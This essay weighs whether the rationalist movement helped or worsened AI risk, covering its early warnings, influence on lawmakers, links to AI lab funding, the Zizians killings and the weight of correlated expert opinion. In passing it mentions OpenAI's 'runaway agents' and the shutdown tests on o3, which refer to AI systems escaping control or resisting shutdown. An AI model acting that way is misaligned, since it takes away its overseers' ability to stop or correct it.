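Nobody can yet observe what a more intelligent generation would do about AI, but the rationalist community, whose members set out to reason better, has been working on the problem for over twenty years. If better reasoning lowers the risk, the community should have noticed the danger earlier than others and acted on it more sensibly. It did notice early, but some of what its members and supporters did next may have made the danger worse.

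### Early warnings and the people who followed them

Yudkowsky was already drafting his chapter on AI as a threat to humanity in 2006, and Pinker still thought AI was progressing very slowly in 2015. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) took the worry from rationalist blogs to the bestseller lists, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. The idea is older than the movement. Alan Turing said in 1951 that we should expect machines to take control at some stage, and in 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good described machines that design better machines. The movement's main contribution was to keep working on the danger for years when the work brought little money or prestige.

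It's harder to say that better reasoning led rationalists to worry about AI early. Yudkowsky's institute began in 2000 with the aim of building a superintelligence, and he became worried about the dangers later. People who expect a technology to transform the world will probably think about its dangers before people who expect little from it, however well either group avoids bias. Supporters count it as a second success that many rationalists took COVID-19 seriously early on. Critics reply that anyone who listened to the World Health Organization could have done the same.

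The movement also supplied people and institutions. MIRI, CFAR and AI Impacts came out of it. The head of Redwood Research, one of the groups that investigated OpenAI's runaway agents, used to work at MIRI. Transformer says that effective altruism, which overlaps heavily with the movement, brought a lot of talent and money into early safety research.

Surveys of how researchers entered the field can help show how much of this the movement caused. In 2020 Open Philanthropy asked about 200 people who worked on long-term risks, or seemed likely to, what had influenced them. Their answers included LessWrong and Yudkowsky's writing. But Open Philanthropy chose people it already thought promising, and nobody can be sure what they would have done without these influences.

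Suppose 300 safety researchers say LessWrong brought them into the field. If 200 of them would have joined three years later anyway, after hearing about the problem from the news or a colleague, the movement permanently added only 100 researchers. It also gained 600 years of work by bringing in the other 200 early, which is valuable if time is short.

### Reach in Washington

For years the people most worried about AI largely avoided the public. Transformer explains that they preferred private meetings with officials and executives, partly because they feared publicity would start a race to build superintelligence. This left them with few allies outside their own circle. In March 2026 a protest against the AI race in San Francisco attracted at most a couple of hundred people, while a network of political groups that support the AI industry reported raising more than $75 million.

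By the autumn, lawmakers were coming to them. Zvi Mowshowitz writes that Representative Greg Casar became convinced of the danger by reading Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Soares used to struggle to get lawmakers' attention, but in September about six members of Congress came to a meeting he had planned with one, asking questions such as how much time was left. At the Senate hearing, Kokotajlo testified alongside Chris Painter, the president of METR, and Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, another group that tests AI systems. One senator asked whether Congress should simply make it illegal for AI to improve itself repeatedly.

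Casar's case is unusually good evidence of the movement's influence, because it connects a particular book to a particular politician. But the Hugging Face attack and Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic contributed a lot to the wider change by getting politicians' attention, and the movement had an explanation ready. According to polling that Mowshowitz quotes, AI's importance to voters rose as much in the week after the resignation as in the whole previous year, although it still ranked only 22nd of 39 issues. The movement may also have contributed to the resignation, since Coxon spent formative years among rationalists in London, according to the news site Talking Points Memo.

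The observer who described the hearing shares the movement's fears and came away delighted, so the account may make the senators look better than they were. Casar's conversion shows that the book persuaded him, but not whether he reasoned well about it.

### Whether the warnings sped up the race

The fear that publicity would start a race turned out to be partly justified, because Bostrom's book was one of the things that motivated OpenAI's founders, as Transformer notes. The movement also has links to the early funding of three leading laboratories:

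- DeepMind's founders met Peter Thiel, one of their first investors, through the Singularity Summit, a conference that Yudkowsky's institute ran. Jaan Tallinn, who later attended a CFAR workshop, also invested early.
- Open Philanthropy granted OpenAI $30 million in 2017, hoping to influence its approach to safety.
- Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX invested about $500 million the next year. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was a major donor to effective altruism until FTX collapsed, and a jury later convicted him of fraud.

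In 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to speed up artificial general intelligence. He said Yudkowsky had got many people interested in it, helped DeepMind get funding and been critical to the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have enjoyed saying this to one of his fiercest critics, but he was well placed to know why he helped start OpenAI.

Warning people about AI could lead some of them to build it. Someone who hears that AI may be the most powerful technology ever, and that a careless developer could kill everybody, can try to stop its development or try to build it first and more carefully. Building it is especially tempting to people who believe they reason better than most. Each new laboratory then gives the others another rival to fear, as in the game with two laboratories.

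Safety research can also speed up AI. In 2017 Paul Christiano, who had discussed alignment with people in the movement for years, and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method for training AI on human judgements of its behaviour. They hoped it would help make AI do what people want. It did, and it is also a large part of why chatbots became good enough to sell.

Defenders of the movement can reply that others would have built the same systems. Researchers at Google published the design behind modern language models in 2017, computing power was getting cheaper every year, and companies in China had their own reasons to compete. It seems right that someone would have built powerful AI anyway, but it might have taken longer if OpenAI hadn't shown everyone else how much money and computing power were worth spending on language models.

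The reply also weakens the case in the movement's favour. If other people would have built the laboratories anyway, others might also have noticed the danger. A defender who treats AI progress as inevitable therefore can't give the movement full credit for every safety researcher it recruited.

Even if the movement did speed up AI, it may have done more good than harm. Suppose that without it, 50 people would have worked on safety for fifteen years before dangerous AI arrived, for a total of 750 years of work. With it, there are 500 people, but AI arrives three years sooner. They still do

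500 × 12 = 6,000

years of work, eight times as much. However, some research has to wait for earlier results, and governments can't negotiate a treaty ten times faster because there are ten times as many researchers. If the missing three years were the ones in which people would have agreed on a treaty, the extra work might not make up for them.

### The Zizians

The worst harm connected with the movement is the six deaths that investigators link to the Zizians, a small group that broke away from the rationalist community in the San Francisco Bay Area. These deaths have little to do with AI laboratories. The group's name comes from the blogger Ziz LaSota. The Independent's *Members of Zizians group attend hearing ahead of Maryland trespassing trial* reports that the authorities describe her as the apparent leader. Her lawyers say that she rejects the name and denies that she and her friends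 formed a cult, according to WTOP News' *A member of the cultlike Zizians group is charged in the killings* (2026).

| Date and place | Who died | Position in the courts |
|---|---|---|
| November 2022, California | Emma Borhanian, an associate of the group | Two other associates deny murdering her and attempting to murder their landlord, Curtis Lind |
| December 2022, Pennsylvania | Richard and Rita Zajko | Their daughter Michelle, charged in June 2026, denies killing them |
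| January 2025, California | Lind | Another associate denies murdering him |
| January 2025, Vermont | David Maland, a border patrol agent, and Ophelia Bauckholt, an associate of the group | Teresa Youngblut denies murdering Maland and could face the death penalty |

Two of the six, Borhanian and Bauckholt, were associates of the group. Border agents shot Bauckholt. Lind shot Borhanian during what he described as an attack on him, in which he suffered dozens of stab wounds. Prosecutors charged the two alleged attackers with her murder, on the theory that they provoked the shooting. Lind was killed shortly before he was due to testify.

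As of November 2026, everyone facing charges had pleaded not guilty, according to HeadTopics' *Zizians Cult Linked to Six Deaths Explored in Andy Ngo's Book*, and no convictions had been reported for any of the deaths. Keays (2026), in *‘If you can’t do it, I’ll do it’*, reports that a September hearing in the Vermont case was the first in more than a year, and that the judge was worried about delays in sharing evidence with the defence.

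Prosecutors say Youngblut got out of the car and fired at the agents without warning. Her lawyers question the official account of what happened beforehand. NEPM's *New court filing raises questions about lead-up to fatal shooting* (2026) reports their claim that the agents already knew Bauckholt's visa was valid, and that more than half an hour after stopping the car, the agents decided to remove the pair by force on suspicion of smuggling people.

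Prosecutors haven't charged LaSota with any of the killings, according to the Romanian news report *Jack „Ziz” LaSota susține că este abuzat în închisoare* (Moise, 2026). She denies a federal charge of possessing guns illegally. On 24 November a judge refused to release her before trial because he considered her dangerous and likely to flee, according to Ngo's *ANDY NGO REPORTS*, which is very hostile to the group. That ruling doesn't establish that she is guilty of anything.

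### Why such groups formed

The Zizians took some of the movement's ideas unusually literally. According to the magazine New Humanist, LaSota considers eating meat similar to murder and believes that a superintelligent AI would agree and punish meat-eaters. Her writing also relies on timeless decision theory, which Yudkowsky developed. Roughly, under this theory, you choose as if you were deciding for everyone who reasons the way you do.

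The theory's advice never to pay blackmailers can be sensible. Suppose a blackmailer demands $100 and threatens to do $1,000 of damage. Paying is cheaper this once, but if blackmailers can tell that you never pay, they have no reason to threaten you. The advice fails if they can't tell, because you will get as many threats as anyone else and lose $1,000 each time instead of $100. Someone who forgets this may think it rational to fight every demand, including a demand for rent.

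Io Dodds, a journalist close to the movement, remembers how compelling it was to go deeper into its ideas when the whole world seemed at stake. She told New Humanist that most people feel a "little alarm" when an apparently logical argument reaches a monstrous conclusion. The article suggests that some Zizians may have learned to ignore this alarm. If so, they gave up a useful check, because a monstrous conclusion is often a sign that a step in the argument is wrong.

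Isolation probably mattered too. New Humanist reports that most of the group are trans and felt somewhat excluded from the wider movement, that their strict veganism separated them further, and that they couldn't afford housing and lived together on boats and then in trucks. Thousands of rationalists have read about the same decision theory without hurting anyone, and plenty of poor or lonely people haven't hurt anyone either. The theory and isolation together seem more dangerous than either alone, since an isolated group has nobody nearby to point out errors in its reasoning.

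Other rationalist groups have become very strange. In *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?*, Ozy Brennan, who belongs to the movement, counts perhaps half a dozen, including two whose members thought they were dealing with demons. Brennan has also argued that people become rationalists because they tend to distrust authority and like to work things out for themselves, not because they are especially good at thinking. They are therefore drawn to unpopular ideas whether or not the ideas are true. On this view, the same trait that led people to take AI risk seriously before it was respectable also led a few of them to believe in demons.

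The movement's institutions anticipated some of the trouble. Salamon tried to keep LaSota out of a fellowship programme because of LaSota's beliefs and earlier behaviour, but a committee overruled her. CFAR stopped inviting LaSota to its events after more of its staff raised concerns. The relationship worsened, and in 2019 police arrested LaSota and others at a protest against a CFAR event.

The Zizians may be too few to tell us much about a movement of thousands. New Humanist puts their number at no more than a dozen. If the movement has 10,000 members, the same number of ordinary Americans would commit roughly two killings in three years, at the national rate of about six homicides per 100,000 people a year. Prosecutors allege that people linked to the Zizians killed four people. That is more than one would expect from well-educated people, but all four cases involve the same few associates,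 so they are closer to one event than to four independent ones.

Brennan's half a dozen groups are stronger evidence of a general problem if they formed separately. But nobody seems to have counted how many groups like these grow out of similar communities, such as meditation centres or small political movements, so it's hard to say whether half a dozen is a lot.

Fear of AI can also lead to violence outside the movement's own groups. In April 2026 police arrested a 20-year-old man on suspicion of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house. Transformer reports that he had written about existential risk and posted 34 messages in the online forum of PauseAI, a campaign group that condemned the attack. Most people who believe the warnings react peacefully, but the more people hear that a few executives may kill everyone, the more likely someone is to decide that violence is justified. Those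 who give the warnings can reduce this danger by offering frightened people something lawful and useful to do.

### How much the movement's agreement is worth

In 2026, as politicians began to listen to warnings about AI, critics asked why so many of the people giving them knew each other. Talking Points Memo worries that so many come from rationalism and effective altruism, and it considers the popular versions of both largely absurd. Another of its articles notes that the same circles are just as prominent among the people building AI. Prospect complains that journalists hardly examined where Coxon's claims came from and assumed that people who make the technology must know best.

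Some people inside the field agree that it is too closed. The main complaints from 17 prominent AI safety experts surveyed about the community's mistakes included that it was too insular and relied too much on theoretical arguments, according to Transformer. Greg Epstein, who studies religion, went further, telling *The New York Times* that the movement isn't far from being a cult. The movement does tolerate more disagreement than one would expect of a cult. Alexander and Yudkowsky can differ widely about the chance of catastrophe without either having to leave, though they may still share the assumptions behind their estimates.

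Shared assumptions greatly reduce what agreement is worth. If n people's errors are equally large and have a correlation of r with one another, their average is as accurate as the average of

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent people. With a thousand people and a correlation of 0.5, this comes to about two. Adding another thousand people from the same circle would make almost no difference, while two equally good judges from elsewhere would double the evidence. Even if the correlation were only 0.1, the thousand would be worth about ten.

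This is a reason to give the movement's agreement little weight but, as Talking Points Memo accepts, it isn't evidence that AI is safe. People outside the movement are also worried, including many of the academics in the AI Impacts survey. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity within ten years above 10%. Prospect reports that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on AI and didn't come to the subject through LessWrong, called this estimate "not unreasonable".

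These opinions aren't fully independent either, because *Superintelligence* was a bestseller and its arguments have since spread widely. Prospect also doubts that engineers understand minds, and says very few cognitive scientists share Hinton's suspicion that today's AI is conscious. That may be a fair criticism of his views on consciousness, but MIRI's argument doesn't depend on AI being conscious. The linguist Emily Bender complains more broadly that the news treats both enthusiasts and prophets of doom in the industry as experts, and ignores the industry's critics or labels them sceptics. If she is right, the public hears more agreement than there is.

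Experiments such as the shutdown tests on o3 depend less on people's beliefs. Anyone with access to a model can repeat them, regardless of their opinion of LessWrong.

### Who joined, and what they would have done otherwise

A fair test of the movement would compare its members with similar people who never joined, because many LessWrong readers were fascinated by superintelligence before they found the site. Suppose one reader in twenty goes to work on AI safety, compared with one programmer in a thousand. Readers would then be fifty times as likely as programmers to do this work. But if one in twenty-five people with the same interest in superintelligence would have done it anyway, the movement increased the number by only a quarter.

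The same problem applies to blaming the movement for the strange groups associated with it. If the movement attracts people who distrust authority and take strange ideas seriously, some of them might have joined an equally extreme group elsewhere. Or the movement may have given them more dangerous ideas than they would otherwise have found. Counting the groups can't distinguish these possibilities.

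The Extropians mailing list offers a partial comparison. Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Hanson all took part in it in the 1990s, and its members, who were enthusiastic about future technology, discussed superintelligence long before LessWrong offered lessons in reasoning. Researchers could trace what the other members later believed and did about AI, and compare those who joined the rationalist movement with those who didn't. If both groups became worried at about the same time, the lessons probably added little to an interest they already shared. If those who joined became worried earlier, that would be some evidence for the movement's claim, although they may have been more careful thinkers to begin with.
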